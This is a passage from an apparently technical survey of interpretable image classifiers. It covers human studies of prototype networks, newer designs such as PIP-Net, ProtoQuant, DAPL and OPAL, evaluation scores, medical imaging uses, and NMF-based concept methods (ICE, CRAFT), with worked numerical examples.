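| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants did better than chance with ProtoPNet but still chose a wrong class almost half the time. They did best here with GradCAM, although its heatmaps show only where the evidence is. When the network's own prediction was wrong, people who used GradCAM found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues don't report this figure for ProtoPNet.

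ProtoPNet did better than GradCAM in the first task. Participants accepted ProtoPNet's correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with a gap of 5.2 points for GradCAM. But they still accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes or has just heard. Someone who reads that two crops are similar will look for a similarity and usually find one. This is plausible, but the study could not isolate the effect of confirmation bias. It had no comparison group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for its answers. Some participants may instead have had a general tendency to say yes.

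Participants also rated how similar the two crops in each of ProtoPNet's pairs looked. The rank correlation between their ratings and ProtoPNet's scores was −0.25 in the four-way task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as the sign of agreement, probably because they ranked ProtoPNet's matches from 1 for the best to 10 for the worst. Under that ranking, people who agree with the network give lower ratings as the rank number rises. The p-values are consistent with this explanation because they match a correlation over ten data points, and each species has ten prototypes.

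With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the result of −0.52 is compatible with either moderate agreement or none. For ProtoTree, where a positive correlation indicates agreement, the correlation was 0.06, which is no evidence of a relationship.

People nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, participants said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

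### A second set of human tests

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to the design of HIVE:

- It tested only two networks that use prototypical parts, on one collection of photographs.
- It asked for ratings on a fine scale, which people interpret differently.
- It showed ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include much more than the region that matched.
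- It took for granted that each prototype makes sense on its own.
- It sorted the prototypes by class and hid their scores, although the network compares the scores of all its prototypes.

The last objection matters most for the 54.5%. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full version overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so their result applies to explanations that show the pictures but leave out the arithmetic.

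Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks and ACE on birds, cars, and a group of cats, dogs and related animals from ImageNet. They outlined the matching region instead of drawing a rectangle around it, and they asked three questions in separate tests. In the first two tests, annotators compared two items at a time and could also answer "both" or "none". The table gives the results for ProtoPNet, ACE and three later networks.

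| Method | Prototype makes sense | Prototype and match look similar | People guess the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |

The middle column shows the main weakness. Annotators found most of TesNet's prototypes sensible, but they saw the same thing in the region that the prototype matched in fewer than half of the cases. This agrees with earlier evidence that similarity in the activations often differs from the similarity people see.

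The exact percentages depend on how the question is asked. For ACE, the annotators found two patches from the same concept similar only 30.6% of the time, whereas participants in Ghorbani and colleagues' intruder test had picked out the odd image 99% of the time. The two tests used different collections, and the intruder test included only the most typical segments. An annotator who sees two acceptable pairs may also choose the better one instead of "both", which would lower all the figures.

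The 96.0% for guessing ProtoPNet's prediction comes from a different task than HIVE's, so it doesn't contradict the HIVE result. Participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes with their relative scores and a number for the class of each, and they had to guess which class the network had chosen. They could often succeed by picking the most common number, without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's prediction. The result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's points system, which they could do even if the pictures meant nothing to them.

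Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found a similar split in a small study with 15 people. Given ProtoPNet's prototypes for one of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, participants named the class correctly 98% of the time, but they judged only 27% of the prototypes totally useful for identifying it. A person can recognise a snowmobile from a few good pictures, even if the others show snow or repeat the same ski.

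Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that a network can be accurate even when its prototypes match image regions very poorly. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal classes with only one prototype per class, although the prototypes looked little like the regions they matched. This is possible because a classifier only has to score the right class above the others. If a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 1.0 to the fox prototype and 0.8 to every other prototype, the network can classify it correctly even though none of the matches is good.

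### Classifying birds by parts of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer encoder, on the 200 bird species. They then replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars.

The simplest way to give a bird classifier car prototypes is to assign car photographs to bird species at random and use them in the projection step. With the best of the three encoders, this reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 74.5%. In a more careful version, Baniecki and Biecek replaced each bird prototype with the most similar car patch, whatever its label, and trained the network a little further. Accuracy was then 85.7%. They repeated both versions with two other encoders, and also used birds from 13 species outside the collection.

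| Encoder | Original prototypes | Cars, simple version | Cars, careful version | Unfamiliar birds, careful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

With the first encoder, accuracy was practically the same whether the new prototypes came from cars or from other birds. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network's prototypes show meaningful parts of the class.

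This may work because a bird's similarities to many different car patches can together indicate where its activations lie, and the last layer can learn which combinations of similarities go with which species. The prototypes then act as reference points rather than examples, much as lighthouses let a sailor work out a ship's position from its distances to them, even though the ship is not at any of them. Yeh and colleagues had made a related point about arbitrary concept directions.

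The network's explanations are still somewhat appealing. In one, the strongest evidence for a least auklet is the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other prototypes seem to link black wings with black car doors, or blue feathers with blue paintwork. Baniecki and Biecek warn that these interpretations are also guesses, open to the same confirmation bias. Readers have even less reason to doubt a resemblance when both crops show birds.

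The experiment does not show that the prototypes of an ordinary network are meaningless. Baniecki and Biecek changed the network deliberately, while normal projection uses only photographs of the right species. The simple version lost 12.7 points, which shows that not every set of patches works. The replacements had to be close to the original prototypes in the activations, and the network had to adapt to them. Even the careful version lost 6.7 points with the smallest encoder. This replacement does not apply to networks without a projection step, such as PIP-Net.

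In further experiments with medical images, Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls a prototype network's training can make the network respond to a hidden trigger that its explanations don't reveal.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and that their pictures should be trusted no more than explanations of an ordinary classifier. The experiments justify asking for separate evidence that a prototype means what it appears to mean. They do not show how often prototypes mislead people in networks that nobody has manipulated, and the human studies are more informative on that question. Baniecki and Biecek still regard prototypes as a useful way to visualise a network and question its reasoning.

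## 2021–2026: Redesigned prototype networks

Later researchers have mostly kept ProtoPNet's structure of an encoder, a layer of prototype scores and a linear head, but they have changed almost every detail. Most redesigns address a specific defect. Researchers first addressed the number of prototypes, since few people would read through 2,000 of them.

### Sharing prototypes

ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each bird species, even when several species have much the same black wing. ProtoPShare reduces this duplication by taking a trained ProtoPNet and repeatedly merging its two most similar prototypes, according to lecture slides by Zielinski (2023), who helped develop the method. Two prototypes count as similar if they respond alike to the training images.

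ProtoPool learns during training which classes should share a prototype. Each class has a fixed number of slots, which are filled from one pool of prototypes shared by all classes. Each slot starts as a set of probabilities over the whole pool (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). Training adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually reduces the noise until each slot settles on one prototype. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of one class.

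ProtoPool also changes the score that reaches the head:

focal similarity = highest similarity in the image − average similarity in the image

Focal similarity is a prototype's highest score in an image minus its average score, so it favours small, distinct parts over backgrounds. If a beak prototype scores 5 at the beak and 1 on average, its focal similarity is 4. If a sky prototype also reaches 5 but averages 4 because sky fills the photograph, its focal similarity is only 1.

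ProtoTree, as described in a poster by Nauta, is a decision tree with one prototype at each branching point. Whether the image contains that prototype decides which branch it follows. Each leaf holds learned class probabilities. A prediction for a bird uses about eight prototypes.

A smaller set of prototypes is not necessarily easier to understand. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) measured the purity of prototypes using the body parts marked in CUB-200-2011. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching image patches and calculated the fraction that contained the same part. If eight of the ten contain a beak, the purity is 0.8.

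| Network | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes in the network | Prototypes per prediction | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

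The fourth column exaggerates PIP-Net's advantage over ProtoPNet because it counts all of ProtoPNet's prototypes but only those PIP-Net prototypes that are noticeably present in the image. For the predicted species alone, ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes and PIP-Net uses four or five.

Of the four older networks, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity. Nauta and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with clip-art pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would describe the happy class with two prototypes, the sun and the dog. But ProtoPNet's training only rewards similarity between images of the same class, so a network with few prototypes could give both objects similar activations and use one prototype for them.

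### How PIP-Net learns what looks alike

Nauta and colleagues therefore train PIP-Net to group similar patches before it learns any class labels. Each channel of the encoder's output is a prototype, so PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors. A channel's value in a grid cell measures how strongly the patch there belongs to that prototype. A softmax makes the values in each cell add up to one, so that each patch ideally belongs to a single prototype. The researchers also enlarged the grid from 7 by 7 cells to 28 by 28 for ResNet-50 and 26 by 26 for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

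In the first stage, they make two altered copies of each training photograph, with changes mild enough that people would still consider the copies similar. The alignment loss compares corresponding patches in the two copies:

L_A = −(average over all patches of log(z′ · z″))

Here z′ and z″ are the channel values of the same patch in the two copies. With three prototypes, the values might be (0.9, 0.1, 0) in one copy and (0.8, 0.2, 0) in the other. Their dot product is 0.9×0.8 + 0.1×0.2 = 0.74, and the loss is 0.30. If the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in both copies, the loss is 0.69 even though they match exactly. The loss is zero only if the same prototype has the value 1 in both copies.

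A network could achieve this by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. A second loss, the tanh loss or uniformity loss, prevents this. It adds up each prototype's presence over a small batch of photographs and penalises each total t by −log(tanh(t)). A total of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.0, while a total of 3 gives only 0.005. A prototype that is missing from the batch therefore incurs a large penalty, but common ones such as sky can still appear more often than others.

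After ten passes through the data, Nauta and colleagues add the class labels and train the whole network for another 60. A prototype's presence is its highest value in any cell, and the head multiplies it by a weight that cannot be negative. Suppose a muzzle prototype has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 4 for "St Bernard", and a coat prototype has a presence of 0.8 and a weight of 3. Together they add 0.9×4 + 0.8×3 = 6 points to the score for "St Bernard". Nauta and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet, on which evidence can only add points.

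To keep the sheet short, training uses log(s² + 1) in place of each class score s. Doubling s from 6 to 12 raises this value only from 3.6 to 5.0. Large weights bring little benefit, so training is more likely to reduce the weights of irrelevant prototypes. In the trained networks, more than 99% of the weights are zero.

If an image contains no prototype that matters to any class, all the scores are close to zero and PIP-Net can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this with thresholds that accept 95% of photographs from the known classes. A network trained on cats and dogs wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. A network trained on birds wrongly accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of cat and dog photographs. These are fairly easy cases, and they do not show how the bird network would treat a species missing from its training data.

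The design also does not guarantee abstention. The softmax outputs in each cell sum to one, even for a patch unlike anything in the training data. The class scores stay low only if the outputs are spread over many prototypes or concentrated on prototypes that have no weight for any class. In the ConvNeXt version, about 495 of the 768 prototypes have a weight for at least one class, so an unfamiliar patch could easily activate one of them.

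The purity results depend heavily on the encoder. With a ResNet encoder, PIP-Net reached 0.65 against ProtoPNet's 0.46. Switching PIP-Net to ConvNeXt raised its purity by 0.28, more than the 0.19 difference between the two methods. The comparison does not include ProtoPNet with ConvNeXt. Class labels also helped, since the ConvNeXt version had a purity of only 0.60 after the first training stage, which does not use them.

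PIP-Net lost some accuracy on more varied images. On 158 ImageNet classes it was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Like ProtoPNet, it cannot count repeated parts.

### Ambiguous patches and rigid parts

Even a pure prototype does not show whether its colour, shape or texture matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* gives another example, a prototype showing a green patch of a spotted catbird. Altering one property at a time showed that texture, contrast and shape mattered but hue did not, so ProtoPNet was apparently responding to the dotted pattern rather than the green a person might look for.

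ProtoConcepts, the method in *This Looks Like Those*, instead shows several training patches for each prototype. If the patches share a shade of blue but differ in shape, the viewer can infer that colour matters. The method can be added to many existing networks, and their accuracy stays comparable. But more examples cannot reveal a property that people don't notice, such as the JPEG compression in the earlier experiment.

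LucidPPN separates colour from the other properties inside the network. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPAL* that LucidPPN depends on another model to find the parts first.

ProtoPNet is also limited because each prototype covers a single cell, while a wing may be folded or spread. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from smaller components whose positions can change. Soria and colleagues explain that the prototype's similarity is a weighted sum over these components.

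ProtoViT applies a similar idea to vision transformers. Each prototype consists of up to four vectors. A greedy search pairs them with patches of the new image, taking the best available match at each step. The prototype's score is the sum of the pairs' cosine similarities. For example, similarities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of 2.95 out of 4, and the separate values show that one vector matched poorly. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT uses projection.

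### Measuring more than accuracy

High accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier's prototypes make sense, since a bird classifier can be accurate even when its prototypes are patches of cars. Human studies such as HIVE are more informative, but they take too much work to repeat for every new design, so researchers also use automatic scores.

Nauta and Seifert (2023) organised the evaluation of prototype networks around the Co-12 list, a set of twelve properties of a good explanation. Schlinge and colleagues cover five of them with 22 scores, 13 of which are new:

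- Output-completeness: whether the highlighted region contains everything that matters to the match. The test adds noise outside the region and measures what changes.
- Continuity: whether the scores remain similar after slight changes to brightness, colour, sharpness and compression.
- Contrastivity: whether different prototypes respond to different things.
- Covariate complexity: whether a prototype corresponds to a part of the object.
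- Compactness: how many prototypes and weights the network uses.

One continuity score is the relative change in similarity, where lower is better. If a prototype's similarity falls from 6.0 to 4.5 after the changes, the score is (6.0 − 4.5) / 6.0, or 25%.

Qihan Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced two other widely used scores. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same marked body part in different photographs, and stability measures whether its matches stay the same after small changes to the image. Both scores require images with marked parts, so Carretero and colleagues, who tested their network on five image collections, could calculate them only for the birds.

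### ProtoQuant: a fixed vocabulary of patches

In many prototype networks, a small change to an irrelevant region of an image can alter which prototypes respond most strongly. To address this, *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) leaves a trained encoder unchanged and learns a codebook of vectors, usually ten times as many as there are classes. Training assigns each latent patch to the vector closest to it in direction, then moves that vector closer to its patches. This stage does not use class labels.

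A new head, similar to PIP-Net's, turns each patch's similarities to the codes into probabilities with a sharp softmax, takes each code's highest probability in the image, and multiplies it by a non-negative weight. Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data, but the squared-distance loss pulls each code towards the middle of a group of patches, whereas ProtoPNet's projection makes each prototype equal to one real patch.

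They tested stability with the benchmark that Sacha and colleagues developed for spatial misalignment.

| Network | Change in similarity | Change in rank | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8 | 0.34 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoViT | 2.92 | 1.28 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
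| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 0.07 | 0.23 | 85.2% | 84.9% |

(For ProtoTree, the paper repeats ProtoPNet's values in five of six columns, probably by mistake.)

ProtoQuant's accuracy and ranking changed least, though this may be partly because the networks use different encoders. Similarity barely changed in the DeiT version, which may also be partly because the sharp softmax pushes scores towards 0 or 1, where small changes in the activations have little effect. The location of the match in the DeiT version was only slightly more stable than in ProtoViT, changing by 20.3 compared with 21.7. A prototype can therefore keep its score while its highlighted region moves.

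### DAPL: different prototypes for different parts

Several prototypes of one class often show almost the same thing. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives an example in which six of ten ProtoPNet prototypes for one bird cover nearly the same area of the wing. The paper's network, DAPL, adds ten attention heads after the encoder. Each head uses its own weights to recalculate every latent patch as a mixture of information from the whole grid. The first head supplies the activations for the first prototype of each species, the second for the second, and so on. An extra loss encourages the heads to produce distinct matches.

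An optional further loss penalises a prototype if too much of its response falls on the background, using a mask that marks the bird in each training photograph.

Lin and Wright propose two scores for the result. Coverage combines precision, the share of prototypes that overlap at least one marked part sufficiently, with recall, the share of parts that at least one prototype covers:

coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

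If eight of ten prototypes match a part and together they cover nine of 15 parts, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.6 and coverage is 0.96 / 1.4, or about 0.69. The other score is

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2

Redundancy measures how much prototypes for the same part overlap, and imbalance measures how unevenly prototypes are spread across parts. With redundancy at 0.4 and imbalance at 0.6, diversity is 0.5.

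| Network, all with DenseNet-161 | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPL with masks | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |

The attention heads and their loss account for most of the improvement in accuracy and coverage over ProtoPNet, but more than half of the gain in diversity comes from the masks, which provide information that ProtoPNet does not receive.

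A useless set of prototypes can also score well. If ten prototypes each covered the whole bird, precision and recall would both be 1. Redundancy would also be 1, but imbalance would be 0, so diversity would be 0.5. Such a set would beat every network in the table on both scores. DAPL's prototypes do not seem to be like this in Lin and Wright's pictures, since the masks concentrate their responses on specific parts. But attention mixes information from across the photograph into each cell, so these pictures may show location even less reliably than ProtoPNet's.

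### OPAL: prototypes chosen before training

Most prototype networks require several training stages and extra losses. Carretero and colleagues try to avoid both with OPAL, which fixes the prototypes in advance. Each class has five channels of its own, and each prototype is the direction of one channel. The encoder has to learn activations that fit these directions.

As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels compete in each cell, and the network keeps the highest value of each channel. It then scales the resulting list of values to length 1, which gives a vector z. Each class c has a fixed anchor a_c, also of length 1, with equal values in the channels of that class and zeros elsewhere. The logit is the negative distance between the two:

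logit = −‖z − a_c‖ = −√(2 − 2 z · a_c)

If each class had only two channels, its anchor would have the value 0.71 in both. If the image activates both channels equally and no others, z equals the anchor and the logit is 0. If it activates only one, the product z · a_c is 0.71 and the logit is −0.77. OPAL therefore gives a higher logit to an image that matches several prototypes of a class than to one that strongly matches a single prototype. Although the directions are fixed, what each channel means still depends on the encoder.

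The logits also cannot serve as ordinary confidence scores. They always lie between −1.41 and 0, so with 200 classes the softmax probability of any class is at most about 2%. This does not affect which class scores highest.

With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL classified 85.6% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network. Across nine encoders and five image collections, it did at least as well as the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons.

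### The baselines do not match

The accuracies of these new networks are hard to compare because their papers use different baselines. Both ProtoQuant and OPAL were tested on birds with a ResNet-50:

| Network | Ordinary ResNet-50 in the same paper | New network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | 84.5% | 82.5% | −2.0 |
| OPAL | 72.6% | 80.8% | +8.2 |

OPAL appears to make its encoder more accurate and ProtoQuant appears to make its encoder less accurate, yet ProtoQuant is more accurate than OPAL. The results with ConvNeXt-Tiny also depend on which baseline is used. OPAL's 85.6% is above the 84.2% that Carretero and colleagues measured for the ordinary network, but below the 88.4% reported by Janusz and colleagues. In Carretero and colleagues' tests, the larger ConvNeXt-Base also did worse on birds than ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests that their training settings did not suit the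 ordinary networks well.

The figures for ProtoPNet vary too. Carretero and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues both give 79.2%, which matches Chen and colleagues' original result with a ResNet-34, a much older encoder than ConvNeXt. Lin and Wright give 76.13% with DenseNet-161, although Chen and colleagues reached 80.1% with that encoder on cropped photographs. Against the 80.1% figure, DAPL's lead is 1.6 points instead of 5.6. Neither Carretero and colleagues nor Lin and Wright include the carefully tuned ProtoPNet from *This Looks Better than That*.

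### Similarities that guarantee a prediction

Abductive latent explanations leave the network unchanged. Each explanation is a set of similarities that guarantees the network's prediction, meaning that no other class could have a higher logit given those similarities. Soria and colleagues describe two ways to build such a set. One adds the highest-scoring prototypes one by one. The other is more precise and gives the similarity between a particular latent patch and a particular prototype.

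Each reported pair limits what the other similarities can be. Suppose a patch is at a distance of 0.2 from one prototype, which is at a distance of 1 from another. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 0.8 and 1.2 from the second prototype. In ProtoPNet, this corresponds to a similarity between 0.53 and 0.94, so the second prototype cannot match this patch closely. It could still closely match another patch, and the network uses the best match in the image, so the procedure has to bound the similarity for every patch. The procedure adds pairs until the limits on the logits show that only one class can have the highest logit.

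The original procedure worked only with ordinary distances, but many newer networks use cosine similarity. Soria and colleagues extend the procedure by converting similarities to angles, which satisfy the triangle inequality. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, the angle between them is about 26 degrees. If a second prototype is 60 degrees from the first, the patch is between 34 and 86 degrees from the second, so their similarity is between 0.07 and 0.83. Also reporting the patch's similarity to a third prototype narrows this range, because the patch must lie in the overlap of two regions on a sphere.

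This kind of guarantee covers the calculation after the encoder. It can show that a few similarities are enough to determine the label, but not what makes the patches similar.

### Letting users correct prototypes

Users can also correct a network through its prototypes. In ProtoPDebug, developed by Bontempelli and colleagues, a person marks prototypes that the network should forget or keep, and further training adjusts the network to match. In ProtoQuant, a user can disable individual codes without retraining. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) extends PIP-Net with rules for detecting inconsistent prototypes and a way to split them.

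Disabling a prototype does not always remove the shortcut behind it, as Gautam and colleagues found with the yellow squares on stop signs. Users therefore need to test the corrected network on images without the shortcut.

### Medical images

Doctors particularly need to check a network's reasons, and medical researchers have adopted prototypes quickly. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 486 studies that used prototypes in medical imaging up to November 7, 2026, including 42 from 2023 and 129 from 2025. It examined 101 of these in detail. Only 26 offered explanations based on image parts or similar cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. Many of the others used prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from a few labelled scans. Le and colleagues chose the 101 studies mainly for their new methods, so these proportions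 may not hold for routine applications.

*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared the prototypes learned by ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a prototype network designed for mammograms. PIP-Net used the fewest prototypes, but in one run only 16 of its 48 corresponded to regions of interest marked in the images. Those 16 represented ten categories of abnormality, and even they were not completely pure.

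*PIPNet3D* (2024) adapted PIP-Net to detect Alzheimer's disease in three-dimensional brain scans. Radiologists assessed 35 of its prototypes, including whether the prediction was right given the highlighted region. Radiologists can judge whether a region makes medical sense, but they can't judge whether the network relied on it. For example, Baniecki and Biecek built a hidden trigger into a PIP-Net for skin lesions. The trigger changed the network's answer from benign to malignant, while the explanation still showed the original prototypes.

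## 2021–2023: Concepts by matrix factorisation, from ICE to CRAFT

Unlike the clustering in ACE, matrix factorisation can describe one image region as a mixture of several concepts and can reconstruct the activations from the concepts, which shows how much information was lost. Zhang and colleagues used it in ICE (invertible concept-based explanation), published in 2021. Fel and colleagues extended the method in CRAFT, which can also split a concept into smaller ones, rank concepts by their effect on the classifier's output and draw a heatmap for each.

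### Taking a table of activations apart

Activations can be written as a table A with one row per image region and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ UVᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or V

Each column of V is a concept, a fixed pattern of channel values. Each row of U shows how much of each concept is in one region.

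In an invented example, two concepts are enough to rebuild the toy St Bernard network's activations for another photograph. Concept 1 is (2, 1, 0), a muzzle with some coat. Concept 2 is (0, 1, 3), some coat with a lot of grass.

| Latent patch | Muzzle | Coat | Grass | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
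| Third | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The three channel columns are A, and the last two columns are U. The third patch is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3), so it contains both concepts. The k-means algorithm in ACE would have to assign it to just one cluster.

Real activations do not fit so neatly, so the algorithm looks for the U and V that minimise

½‖A − UVᵀ‖²

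where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Finding the best pair is too hard in general. But if V is fixed, finding the best U is an easy convex problem, and the same holds the other way round. Programs therefore alternate between the two until the error stops falling, which may happen before they reach the best solution overall.

The ban on negative numbers suits these activations because most convolutional networks use ReLU, a function that replaces every negative value with zero. An activation then records how much of a pattern is present, which cannot be negative. The ban also means that concepts cannot cancel each other out. The first patch has no grass, so it contains none of concept 2. A factorisation that allows minus signs could describe the same patch as "the average patch minus some lawn", which is difficult to illustrate with image crops.

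NMF can have more than one solution. For example, two patches with activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be rebuilt exactly from the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also from the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2). Fel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and find it reassuring that their test results varied little between runs, but similar results do not prove that each run found the same concepts.

### ICE: concepts from the grid

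ICE stacks the latent patches of many photographs of one class into a single table. In a ResNet50, each photograph adds 49 rows of 2,048 numbers. After factorisation, every patch has a coefficient for every concept, so the coefficients of one concept form a 7 by 7 map of each photograph. To show a concept to a user, Zhang and colleagues pick the photographs with the highest average coefficient, rescale each map from 0 to 1, and highlight the area above 0.5.

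They recommend using the last grid before global average pooling, because the rest of the network is then linear and each concept has one fixed weight for the class. If v₁ and v₂ are the concepts, w the weights of the head, b the bias, and ū₁ and ū₂ the average coefficients over the grid, then

logit ≈ b + ū₁(v₁ · w) + ū₂(v₂ · w)

The toy head has weights of 3, 1 and 0 and a bias of −1. Concept 1 therefore has a weight of 3×2 + 1×1 = 7, and concept 2 has a weight of 1. Their average coefficients are 0.75 and 1, so they contribute 5.25 and 1 to the logit, which is 5.25 + 1 − 1 = 5.25. Concept 2 has the higher coefficient but less than a fifth of the effect. The coefficients of different concepts are not really comparable, since one can double a concept and halve its coefficients without changing the product. The contributions can be compared because this rescaling doesn't change them.

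Kůr and colleagues prove that for a linear head these contributions and the bias add up to the logit of the rebuilt activations. Removing the concept, adding it to an empty representation, and multiplying its coefficient by the gradient all give the same contribution. Any gap between the sum and the network's actual logit comes from reconstruction error. In their ResNet-50 experiments, the gap at the last grid was about a tenth of the maximum their bound allows, partly because errors in different patches cancelled out in the average.

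At earlier layers, a concept's effect depends on what else is in the image. At these layers, ICE uses the average gradient as the concept's weight, which may be wrong for any particular photograph.

### How well ICE's concepts hold up

Zhang and colleagues fed the activations rebuilt by ICE through the head and compared the results with the original predictions, using 5 to 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative values, reproduced the predictions best. NMF came close, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts, using the rebuilt activations for classification lowered accuracy by 2–5%. The test was fairly easy because only the network's top five classes counted as candidates.

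ICE's fidelity measure does not check the importance scores. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) scrambled only the importance scores of an explanation that reproduced a network perfectly, and the explanation still got a perfect score. This is a flaw in the measure more than in ICE, whose weights follow directly from the head when it is linear. It matters more for methods that have to estimate importance.

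Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with 157 people, divided into nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three ways of finding concepts. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts it showed. With NMF they were right 74.4%, 62.6% and 81.1% of the time on the three networks, and with k-means 66.3%, 44.8% and 78.6%. Only the difference on the second network was statistically significant (p = 0.019), which is unsurprising with about 17 people per group. PCA's concepts were harder to recognise, with participants right 38–57% of the time.

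The case for NMF over clustering therefore rests mainly on the better reconstruction. People recognised its concepts at least as well, and perhaps better.

### CRAFT: concepts from crops

Fel and colleagues begin by collecting all the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because they want to understand the network rather than the people who labelled the photographs. If a network classifies 100 photographs as "shovel" but 20 of them show something else, someone who studies only the 80 correct ones could miss the cue that caused the errors.

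CRAFT then takes crops from these images, enlarges each to the network's input size and averages its activations over the grid, so that each crop becomes one row of A. The researchers used 25 concepts in all their experiments. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, along with a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Crops avoid the grey filling that ACE put around its segments. They are also closer to the images modern networks are trained on, since many training procedures crop and mix photographs. But enlarging the crops hides differences in scale, as it did in ACE.

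Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds localised concepts, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. This is hard to reconcile with ICE's procedure, which puts all latent patches into the same table regardless of position, so one grass concept can match grass anywhere in the image. A clearer advantage of crops is that their activations depend only on the pixels inside them, so a user can see everything that produced a crop's concept score. A latent patch late in the network also contains information from elsewhere in the photograph, as Karjauv's masking test showed.

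For a new photograph with activations a, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients u that minimise ½‖a − uVᵀ‖². These coefficients show how much each concept CRAFT has already found contributes to the photograph's activations.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Both ACE and ICE require the user to choose a layer. The choice matters because the activations of images in the same class become more alike towards the end of a network, and Fel and colleagues argue that separate concepts merge along the way. A late layer may therefore produce a concept whose crops seem to have little in common. Their remedy is to factorise such a concept again:

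1. Rank all the crops by their coefficient for the unclear concept.
2. Keep the top 10%, which would be 200 out of 2,000 crops.
3. Record the activations of these crops at an earlier layer.
4. Apply NMF to the new table, which gives the sub-concepts.

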